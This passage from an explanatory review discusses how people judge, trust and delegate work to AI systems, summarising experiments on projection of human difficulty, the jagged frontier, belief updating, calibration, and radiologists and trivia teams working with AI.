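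More than half of the Morgan group thus made a choice that the theory rules out for anyone who projects fully, so many of them either projected only partly or came to rely on experience instead. The evidence that the black box reduced all-AI choices is stronger than the evidence that it increased correct divisions. An earlier sample of 309 people showed only the first effect. The second appeared only after Dreyfuss and Raux told participants that one set of problems was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The black-box description also lowered expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in all-AI choices remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this.

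Giving every problem to the AI was a fairly small mistake here. On average, it would produce 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division of problems between people and the AI, and 10.1 for using people throughout. Compared with that best division, someone who rejected the AI because it failed on easy problems would lose more than three times as many correct answers as someone who trusted it with everything. This comparison would be different if mistakes on easy problems had serious consequences.

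### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge an AI by how strange its mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting advice website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of questions whose answers people have checked. When it misunderstands a question, it gives a sound answer to a different one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

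In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were not. About half the participants saw errors that other parents had rated as relatively understandable, while the rest saw stranger errors in reply to questions with the same meaning. Parents had rated the two sets about equally useless.

The strange errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the difference in choosing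 the link is better evidence than the difference in use.

Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as projection, because Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a person's and most of its answers are useful. The experiment clearly shows that people draw conclusions from how human an error looks. It is less clear that they were wrong to do so, since they had seen only five conversations and nobody had told them how Dewey chose its answers. A very strange answer can be a sign that a chatbot often misunderstands questions, though apparently it wasn't for Dewey.

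### The jagged frontier

AI ability has an uneven boundary, which *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) named the jagged frontier. An AI may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to people. Projection therefore does more harm than it would if an AI could do everything below a certain level of difficulty.

Lijo used figures from their experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to estimate the effect of a wrong answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting. One assignment inside the frontier was to develop ideas for a new product and plans for selling it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary written when the study appeared in a journal, reports that consultants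 with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case, which required consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the decisive point in the interviews. In Lijo's figures, the share of right answers was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4 alone, and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. A short lesson on prompting evidently did not teach consultants when to doubt the system. The lesson may have made them rely on GPT-4 more, but the results alone are not enough to establish that.

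Most of the consultants could have solved the case themselves. According to Harvard Business School, those who got it wrong tended to do so because they trusted GPT-4's analysis. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often consultants meet such tasks in their normal work.

The GDPval and OpenAI results in the previous section show that GPT-4's frontier is out of date. AI's abilities are still uneven, since OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code. Someone who learned in 2023 that AI could not combine interviews with a spreadsheet needs to test that again, and someone who has concluded from its recent successes that it can do everything needs to test that too.

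### From one answer to other questions

People learn what an AI system can and can't do one answer at a time, and have to guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the "human generalization function". It gives a person's belief about whether an AI will answer one question correctly, once the person has seen how it answered another.

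In an online survey, respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed AI would get a question right, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics, literature and logical puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate. A wrong answer in chemistry might lower their estimate for a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy had little effect on their estimate for arithmetic.

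A small language model, BERT, learned to predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it identified the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32%.

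People often generalised badly. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, but got a nearly identical problem wrong. The second example is a bigger problem for a delegator, because she would record the agent's successes by kind of task. If near-identical tasks can have different outcomes, she needs several results for each kind before she can rely on the agent to do it.

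A better model can be less reliable in use if people generalise wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly limits the first to arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all three. If she has 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives her 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She is still better off with the second model if wrong answers are easy to find and fix, but not if each one does more harm than a right answer does good.

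Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the performance of eight of them with BERT's predictions of what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569. When the scoring suited someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, below the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392.

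According to one survey, capable models can inspire false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the difference between models is small. At the 99% setting, a model's score is little more than people's average doubt about the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed. The score is also adjusted for how often each model was right, so GPT-4 gets little credit for failing fewer questions. Since respondents did not know which AI they were judging, the survey could not show whether people expect different things of a model they know to be strong. The warning is still useful, but these figures do not show that GPT-4 would have done more damage than Alpaca.

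### What people carry from task to task

A single AI system can now edit text, plan trips and interpret pictures, so a user's experience with it on one task can affect what she expects of it on another. Biswas and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning one-day trips and 90% at answering questions about images. Each of the 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, and every possible order of the tasks was equally common. In each round, participants accepted the AI's answer or gave their own, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

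Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone's final estimate of the AI's accuracy in one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was three to four points higher. Some of this may be a difference between people, since someone who is generous to AI in one task will probably be generous in the next. The coefficient was 0.43 in a simple comparison and 0.30 in a model that allowed for such differences. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' own final estimates. Generosity can't explain that, because the order of tasks was random.

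Biswas and colleagues treat complete resetting as the rational standard. That is too strict, because a system that does well at one task may be well made in general, and participants had no reason to rule this out. This assumption happened to mislead them in the experiment. Participants went from the task with 90% accuracy to one with 30% or 60%, and from the task with 30% to one with 60% or 90%, so better performance on one task predicted worse performance on the next. The experiment shows that people carry beliefs over between tasks, but it does not show whether carrying over three or four points in ten is too much for real systems.

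The large difference between Vafa's television comedy and this result may reflect the amount of evidence, since survey respondents saw one answer and participants here saw ten in a row. Impressions can also spread between systems. Biswas and colleagues discuss work by Richardson and colleagues (2024), who found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Someone choosing among several models may therefore judge the rest unfairly after a bad week with one.

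Participants' starting estimates also varied with their general trust in automation. Each additional point on a five-point trust scale went with an estimate about eight points higher. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy started out only slightly more optimistic.

Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that people's mental models of an AI, and how they used those models to decide whether to accept or override its recommendations, could affect how well the person and the AI performed together.

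### How fast should a belief change?

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. For an agent that either succeeds or fails, there is a simple way to apply it. The analyst expresses her starting belief as a number of imagined past successes, a, and failures, b, which statisticians write as Beta(a, b). Her estimate of the success rate is a/(a + b). After s successes in n real attempts, it becomes

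(a + s)/(a + b + n).

Suppose a manager estimates an AI agent's success rate at 70% and represents this belief as Beta(7, 3), as if she had already seen seven successes in ten attempts. The agent then succeeds at four of the next ten tasks. Her new estimate should be (7 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 55%. This is halfway between the 70% she expected and the 40% she observed because her starting belief and the new evidence each count as ten attempts.

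Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. If the analyst did the same, she would stop at 62.5%, which may be enough to change her decision. Suppose a task takes her three hours by hand and 1.8 hours to instruct the agent and check its work, so delegating saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule she should now do the task herself, but at 62.5% she keeps delegating. She then loses nine minutes per task on average if the true success rate is 55%, and 36 minutes if it is 40%.

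The experiment compared participants with a standard based on their own predictions. Before each task, they said how they would revise their estimate if the AI's next answer was right, and if it was wrong. The larger the change someone foresees, the weaker their starting belief. Biswas and colleagues used these predictions to work out a and b for each person. The half-rate result therefore means that people changed their minds about half as much as their own predictions implied. Some gave answers that made no sense, such as a higher estimate after a mistake. With the strictest rule for excluding these, the rate was 0.52, based on 3,430 changes in belief. Looser rules gave 0.47 to 0.49, so the choice of rule made little difference.

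Ten rounds are too few to tell whether such people are slow to revise their estimates or stuck. A starting belief of Beta(21, 9) also gives an initial estimate of 70%, which falls to 62.5% after four successes in ten. An analyst who held that belief would be following Bayes' rule but would have overestimated how much she knew at the start. The two explanations lead to very different estimates over further rounds if the agent keeps succeeding at 40% of tasks.

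| How she revises her estimate | After 4 successes in 10 | After 40 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, starting from Beta(7, 3) | 55% | 43% |
| Bayes' rule, starting from Beta(21, 9) | 62.5% | 47% |
| Half the change that Bayes' rule requires from Beta(7, 3) | 62.5% | 56% |

Someone who only started out too sure would be nearly right after a hundred tasks, while someone who always made half the required change would never go below 55%. Whether experience makes people better judges, which a later section covers, depends largely on which of these is closer to the truth.

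People could take too little notice of an AI's ordinary results and still lose trust sharply after a mistake that no competent person would make. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their judgments slowly on average, but they measured only the change after right and wrong answers, without regard to how hard each question was. The analyst can guard against both problems by counting every success and failure equally, however dull or ridiculous, unless she has evidence that ridiculous errors predict others.

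The finding that beliefs about the AI drove delegation more than self-confidence did comes from the same data. When Biswas and colleagues considered the two together, ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of accepting its answer by about 21%, while ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Both clearly matter, but given the margins of error, the difference in the size of their effects could be due to chance.

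The simulation is a limited guide to managing agents because participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and accuracy stayed constant within each task. At work, an analyst may wait weeks to learn that a summary of employment law was wrong, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime. Old results should count for less after the model changes, so a person who applies Bayes' rule as if nothing had changed will also be too slow to adjust.

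### Is projection a reasonable first guess?

Human projection can be useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call it an error. A new user knows very little about an AI but a great deal about people. If tasks that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the AI, she can make useful predictions about thousands of tasks before trying any. If she ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately, she would avoid false assumptions but might take so long that she missed much of the benefit. Which approach is better depends on how closely AI difficulty matches human difficulty.

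In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, how hard a problem was for people had almost no relation to how hard it was for the AI, but those data come from GPT-3.5 and school mathematics. A current model would probably solve almost all of the 414 problems, leaving too few failures to show a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite two tests of AI assistants, from 2023 and 2024, in which the AI often failed at tasks that were simple for people. Those results are too old to show whether this is still true at the end of 2026.

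OpenAI's figures on its own agents are more recent, though indirect, evidence. In both March and October, the agents' success rate was about ten points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, so someone relying on projection would have been right about which were harder for the agents. But the success rates for monitoring and serving code differed by 54 points, so the kind of task was a much better guide to success than its length.

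This comparison is rough because length is only one aspect of difficulty, and a long task can consist of many easy steps. The researchers may also have withheld long tasks that looked hopeless, which would make length seem less important than it is. Even so, the comparison supports projection as a first guess and is evidence against relying on projection for long once there are results for a particular kind of work.

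The analyst can adjust faster to an AI's results by giving her first guess little weight. Suppose she guesses that the AI will succeed at a new kind of task 70% of the time, as she thinks a competent person would, and counts that guess as three attempts. If the AI then succeeds four times in ten, her estimate falls to (2.1 + 4)/(3 + 10), or about 47%. Had she counted the guess as ten attempts, a Beta(7, 3) prior, her estimate would be 55%. If she also keeps a separate count for each kind of task, a failure at grammar can lower her estimate for grammar without changing her estimate for wage tables.

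## Do people delegate the right tasks?

To delegate well, people need to know where they would fail themselves, as well as how often the AI succeeds. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which good delegation depended almost entirely on participants' judgement of their own ability. The researchers told participants how accurate the AI was, paid them for every right answer whether it was theirs or the AI's, and let them decide whether to delegate each item. Participants still delegated badly, though most seem to have been trying to delegate well.

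### A hundred pictures

The task was to say what a photograph showed. Fügener and colleagues took 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a collection researchers use to test image recognition, and offered ten possible labels for each. The AI, a version of the image classifier GoogLeNet, labelled 77 of the 100 correctly. The participants, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, earned five cents for each right answer.

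Some participants labelled every picture themselves. Others could pass a picture to the AI, whose answer counted as theirs, though they never saw it. In a third arrangement, the AI delegated to people. Fügener and colleagues had another group label all the pictures, then calculated what would have happened if the AI had used the person's answer whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

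| Arrangement | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 146 | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 149 | 89.9% |

The last row counts a picture as right if either the person or the AI labelled it correctly.

Participants with the button did 2.4 points better than those without it, which could easily be chance, and they would have done better still by pressing it every time. Much more was possible. People working alone mislabelled 28.3% of the pictures, but the person and the AI were both wrong on only 10.1%, so the AI could have corrected nearly two thirds of people's mistakes. To get all of that benefit, a participant needed to know nothing about the AI's strengths. If she passed on exactly the pictures she would have got wrong, she could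 not lose by it, however bad the AI was. (The analyst pays for each hand-over in checking time, so she cannot be quite so free with it.)

Among the 59 easier pictures, which at least 70% of people could label unaided, participants delegated more often as difficulty increased. Among the other 41 pictures, which were harder, difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated.

### Metaknowledge or dislike of algorithms?

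People sometimes avoid algorithms even when using them would improve results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm that made mistakes faster than in a person who made mistakes at the same task, which they called "algorithm aversion". If aversion explained the poor delegation, the remedy would be to persuade people to trust the algorithm. But those who delegated poorly might also have lacked a good rule for delegating, or the self-knowledge to apply one. Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people to separate these explanations.

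Everyone now rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group received advice to delegate any picture they rated below 4. In the third group, the computer delegated those pictures automatically.

| Group | Share of pictures delegated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation | 33.5% | 77.5% |

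The advice more than doubled delegation, and the advised group delegated as many pictures as the computer did for the third group. People who disliked the AI would probably not have delegated so much. In all three groups, participants also delegated the pictures they felt least sure of. Yet the additional delegation did little to improve accuracy. Automatic delegation was more accurate than free choice, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and neither automatic delegation nor advice did clearly better than the AI alone.

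The problem was mainly in the certainty ratings. Certainty fell as difficulty rose among the easier pictures but hardly changed among the harder ones, so participants were applying a sound rule to bad information. Fügener and colleagues conclude that participants lacked metaknowledge, and stress that people are unaware of this lack. People who are wrongly sure of an answer therefore see no reason to reconsider it, whereas people who distrust an AI know that they do and may change their minds.

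Participants did know something about their own ability, though. People in the free-choice group correctly labelled 43% of the pictures they kept at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The comparison between certainty and difficulty uses averages for each picture, which can hide what individuals know. For example, someone who owns a particular breed of dog may easily recognise it in a picture that most people label wrongly.

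Some of the shortfall may also have come from the AI. Under automatic delegation, people kept about two thirds of the pictures. If they got 87% of those right, the AI must have got only about 59% of the rest right, since the total was 77.5%. That would mean the pictures people were unsure about were also hard for the AI, so delegating them would have helped less than the AI's overall accuracy suggests.

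The experiments also don't entirely rule out reluctance to delegate. Under automatic delegation, people tended to report high certainty however hard the picture was, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some did so to keep pictures from going to the AI. In a later experiment in 2021, half the participants delegated at most one of their 100 pictures, although participants' average accuracy was only about 54% and the AI's was still 77%. Fügener and colleagues link the low accuracy to a general decline in work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. But a participant who just wanted to finish could have delegated all 100 pictures and earned more.

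That experiment tested the effect of feedback. After each picture, about half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. They delegated 12.4% of the pictures, compared with 12.0% among those without feedback, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs after feedback, but they had only one success rate to learn for each kind of task. In the picture experiment, someone who found out that she had confused two breeds of dog learned little about whether she would recognise the next object.

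### What it is worth to know how good one is

People often decide how much weight to give an AI's suggestion instead of handing over the whole decision. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024 working paper; published in *Management Science* in 2026) measured how much calibration matters in that situation.

Caplin and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate, while the others never saw one. Everyone who saw the estimates knew that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best, and nobody received feedback. The researchers measured each participant's ability by how often their estimates fell on the right side of 50% for photographs without AI. They measured calibration by the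 gap between a participant's average confidence and accuracy.

The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. It helped weaker participants more and, among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated. Each additional standard deviation of calibration added about 1.4 points to the gain, a fifth of the average gain. The coefficients imply the following gains, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

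| | Low calibration | High calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

So the people who gained most were bad at the task and knew it. The more confident participants lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while the less confident lost out where it was wrong, because they deferred to it. Four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. About two thirds of the people with AI would have scored higher if they had copied all its answers.

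This measure covers calibration but not discrimination. Someone with a perfect score knows roughly how much to defer to the AI overall, but not necessarily on which photographs. The people labelling pictures for Fügener and colleagues had the harder task of knowing which pictures to delegate.

Caplin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated, meaning that they knew their own accuracy exactly. They compared a participant at the 75th percentile of predicted accuracy with one at the 25th. AI narrowed the gap between them by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. With both AI and perfect calibration, the gap would be 2.30 points, 61% smaller than without AI. Perfect calibration without AI would leave it almost unchanged, at 5.80. The weakest participants also tended to be the worst calibrated, so they missed much of the help AI could have given them.

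Caplin and colleagues' estimate of the benefit of becoming well calibrated is less secure than the rest of their analysis, because they could randomly assign access to the AI but not calibration. The estimate assumes that someone who became calibrated would benefit as much as someone who already was, but calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as taking more care. General intelligence, at least, does not seem to explain the result, because the effect of calibration barely changed when the analysis included scores on a reasoning test.

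### Radiologists

Few people have trained to guess ages from photographs, and experts might judge their own abilities better. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Martin also worked on the age-guessing experiment, so this is not an independent replication, though the data are public and come from other researchers. A reading counted as right if it agreed with a panel of five experts on whether a finding, such as pneumonia, was more likely present than absent.

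The radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. As in the age-guessing experiment, those with lower accuracy and better calibration gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an additional 0.49 percentage points. This is a small difference, about one more correct judgement in two hundred, but it is almost as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

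An earlier version of the paper covered only 68 radiologists. The larger sample makes the pattern more believable, but it is still fragile. The association between calibration and benefit pointed the same way in all of Martin's checks, but in several it could have been due to chance. One of those checks used only the largest group, 159 radiologists who read different patients' X-rays with and without AI. Another used a finer measure of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence.

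Knowing one's own accuracy, even exactly, is also not enough to use advice well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the experiment that produced these data and found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If the same shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their readings are not two separate pieces of evidence, and a radiologist who counts them as two will be too confident whenever they agree.

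Another experiment fits the idea that overconfident people override good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on an AI, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment.

### Judging work done with an AI

These studies measured how well people knew their unaided ability. People may find it harder to judge their performance once an AI has contributed to the work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once for each. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. People in a large earlier sample solved an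 average of 9.5 without AI.

Participants' confidence in individual answers did little to help them find mistakes, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, confidence was higher for the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. On this test, people without AI usually show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which weak performers overestimate their scores and strong ones underestimate theirs. Among people with AI, even the best group overestimated its score, and the effect did not appear in a statistical model.

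Much of what looks like poor self-knowledge in these participants may have been too much faith in GPT-4o. After the test, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, about four more than the 13.7 it solved on average. They overestimated their joint work with it by a similar amount, three and a half problems. They also guessed that they would have solved 11.6 without help, about two more than the earlier sample managed, so they probably overrated themselves too. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the problems, and people who gave the same estimates today would be underestimating their results.

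A second experiment, with 452 people and its own group without AI, produced the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants could earn extra pay by judging their performance accurately, so a lack of incentive is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

Two advice-taking experiments had more mixed results. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Participants could request a plan from an AI, and did so for 81% of the events. They asked more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. Plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. However, the experimenters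 had removed one important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 15% of the plans made with advice and 30% of those made without it.

Among people who asked, those with more confidence in their own planning wrote slightly less complete plans. Among people who declined, those with more confidence wrote more complete plans, but this relation was so weak that it may not exist. The difference between the two relations was only just statistically significant, and Colombatto and colleagues treat it with caution.

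In the second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to see advice or not. This time, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice did not detectably change that relationship. Seeing advice increased participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves, but not their confidence about a later event they had to plan alone.

The difference between the experiments may come from who asked for help, since people who wanted advice in the first may already have differed from those who didn't. Participants rated their confidence before they saw any advice, so the advice cannot have distorted those ratings. But confident people copied less from the AI's long, detailed plans, and copying raises a score that counts steps. That alone could make confident people who asked for advice look badly calibrated. A person's confidence in her own planning is a poor guide to the quality of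 a plan that is mostly the AI's.

### Muting a teammate

Quiz players did better when they had to decide whether to let an AI act alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two live trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had two AI teammates per game, from a pool of 16 built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some questions, people and AIs raced to answer first. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Nobody could check an AI's answer before it counted, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game.

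Teams decided whether to mute their AIs mostly by how accurate the AIs had recently been. They also muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had left their AIs on throughout, and that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. Some delay is unavoidable when people have to learn from an AI's mistakes.

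Feedback alone can't explain why these teams did so much better than the people labelling pictures, because it made no difference in the picture experiments. The two groups' decisions required different knowledge. To decide when to mute an AI, a team needs a rough idea of how reliable it is over a run of questions, which everyone at the table can see. Participants in the picture experiments already had the AI's accuracy, but they lacked a way to tell which of their own answers were wrong. The quiz players also had years of practice at judging whether they knew an answer. They were wrong on 20% of the questions they raced to answer, compared with 29% for the AIs.

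On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from both AIs and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. They rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7% of the time) or failed to adopt a right answer when their own was wrong (3.9%). But when one AI repeated their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. Like the radiologists, they seem to have treated agreement as stronger evidence than it was.

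The teams that knew the most trivia were not the best at using AI. One strong team relied on it too little, one weak team relied on it too much, and teams in the middle had the best balance. Nine teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people's ability when working alone is only moderately related to their ability when working with AI.

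### When keeping a task is not a mistake

Participants in most of these experiments were trying to get answers right, so it is easy to tell when they chose badly. At work, people also care about other things, such as whether they enjoy a task. In the earlier example, the analyst's summary of Polish employment law took her four hours by hand and an average of 3.4 hours with the agent. If she writes it herself because she enjoys legal work, she spends an average of 36 more minutes on it. She may think that worthwhile, but her employer, who pays for the extra time, may not.

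Someone who writes a summary herself instead of delegating it to an AI agent may be making a mistake or acting on a preference. One way to tell is to ask what she would do if she knew how often the agent succeeds. If she believes it fails half the time, and would delegate the summary on learning that it succeeds nine times in ten, she is making a mistake. If she would still write it herself, she has a preference, and more information about the agent won't change her decision. Many decisions involve some of both. People who enjoy a task may also be slow to notice that an AI has become good at it.

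A November 2026 survey of 289 US adults on delegation in 45 scenarios found that trust, prior use of AI and personal fulfilment all mattered to whether people would delegate. Fulfilment is a preference, but trust depends at least partly on beliefs about what the AI can do, which can be wrong. Prior use could matter because people have learned where AI helps, have formed a habit, or liked AI to begin with and so started using it sooner. A survey cannot easily separate these explanations, and people may choose differently in an imagined scenario than under a real deadline.

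The distinction also affects how to interpret the low delegation rates in the picture experiments. Some participants may have enjoyed labelling pictures, or felt that they ought to earn their pay. Doing the work themselves would have cost them little, since at five cents a picture, someone who labelled all hundred and got 72 right earned only about 25 cents less than if they had delegated everything to the AI. But these motives cannot be the whole explanation, because people who received the advice readily delegated more and still gained little.

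### Choosing the model

Someone who has decided to delegate may still have to choose between AI systems. The trivia teams took turns picking AI teammates before each round. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge them by their play. Teams tended to pick the better agents earlier. The correlation between an agent's popularity and the points it earned was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one. People who watch several agents do the same work can apparently rank them fairly well, though each correlation is based on only eight agents and the second could be due to chance.

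Most users never see such a direct comparison and may instead go by how much is at stake. In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, use of Opus, a larger and more expensive model than the company's Sonnet and Haiku, rises with the wage value of the task. This makes sense if the more expensive model succeeds more often. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and for an additional $10 a person can use a model that succeeds 80% of the time instead of 70%. If instructing and checking take equally long with both models, the better one saves 0.3 hours on average. That is worth $6 to someone whose time costs $20 an hour and $24 to someone whose time costs $80, so the extra $10 is worthwhile only for the second person.

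But the same pattern would appear if users assumed that well-paid work is harder for an AI, which would be another case of human projection. A cheap model may handle some highly paid tasks as well as an expensive one, and some poorly paid tasks may need the better model. Finding out whether users choose well would require running the same tasks on both models, because data on which model people used do not include what the other would have produced.

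## Is directing AI agents like managing people?

Once the analyst has decided who does what, she has to explain the work, answer questions about it and judge the result, as managers do with their staff. If directing AI agents takes the same skill, companies already employ many people who have it. But an experienced manager could make mistakes by treating an agent like a member of staff if the skills only partly overlap.

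### Old skills, new workers

Many professions have a standard document for handing over work. Mollick's examples in One Useful Thing include the film director's shot list, the software developer's requirements document and the Marines' five-paragraph order. Each explains the purpose of the work, the limits of the recipient's authority, what counts as finished and what to check before handing it in. Mollick finds that these documents also work well as prompts. An analyst who asks for "a summary of Polish employment law" without mentioning that her company's main concern is notice periods will probably be disappointed, whether she asks a colleague or an agent.

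Mollick's evidence comes from the startup class mentioned earlier. Most of the students were in an executive MBA programme and worked as doctors, managers or company leaders. They had four days to create a startup, using coding agents for the prototype and chatbots for market research, financial models and pitches. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature. Mollick estimates that the students got about ten times as far as earlier classes did in a semester without AI. He had few established methods to teach them, and he credits their success to knowing how to define a problem and recognise bad work.

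The class shows that people who have hardly ever written code can build a working prototype in four days with AI. That conclusion needs no control group, because almost none of them could have done it without AI. But nearly everyone had both management experience and the tools, so the class can't show that the experience explains their success. The comparison with earlier classes measures, at best, the effect of the tools, and Mollick made it himself, knowing which students had used AI. To test his explanation, he would have to give the same tools to people who had never managed anyone. The next section covers the success rates of managers who use Claude Code, which come somewhat closer to that comparison. Mollick also doesn't separate management skill from knowledge of the subject. A doctor who notices that a medical report is wrong is using her knowledge of medicine, and she might be a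 poor manager.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, find familiar management lessons in Anthropic's account of how it built Claude Research, a feature in which a lead AI agent divides a question among other agents. Anthropic advises giving those agents a clear objective, specifying the output, suggesting tools and setting limits. It also found that such teams do badly when all the agents need the same context. Schneier and Sanders point out that people, too, are slow when they have to coordinate closely.

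However, Anthropic attributes 80% of the differences in performance between such systems to how much computing they used, although a system can only use a lot of computing at once if the lead agent divides the work sensibly. The manager in this example is also an AI, so the example is better evidence that agents need clear instructions than that human managers are good at giving them.

### The same leaders with people and with AI

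In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people lead both human teams and teams of AI agents. They wanted a cheaper way to measure leadership, but their experiment is also the most direct test of whether directing AI agents is like managing people.

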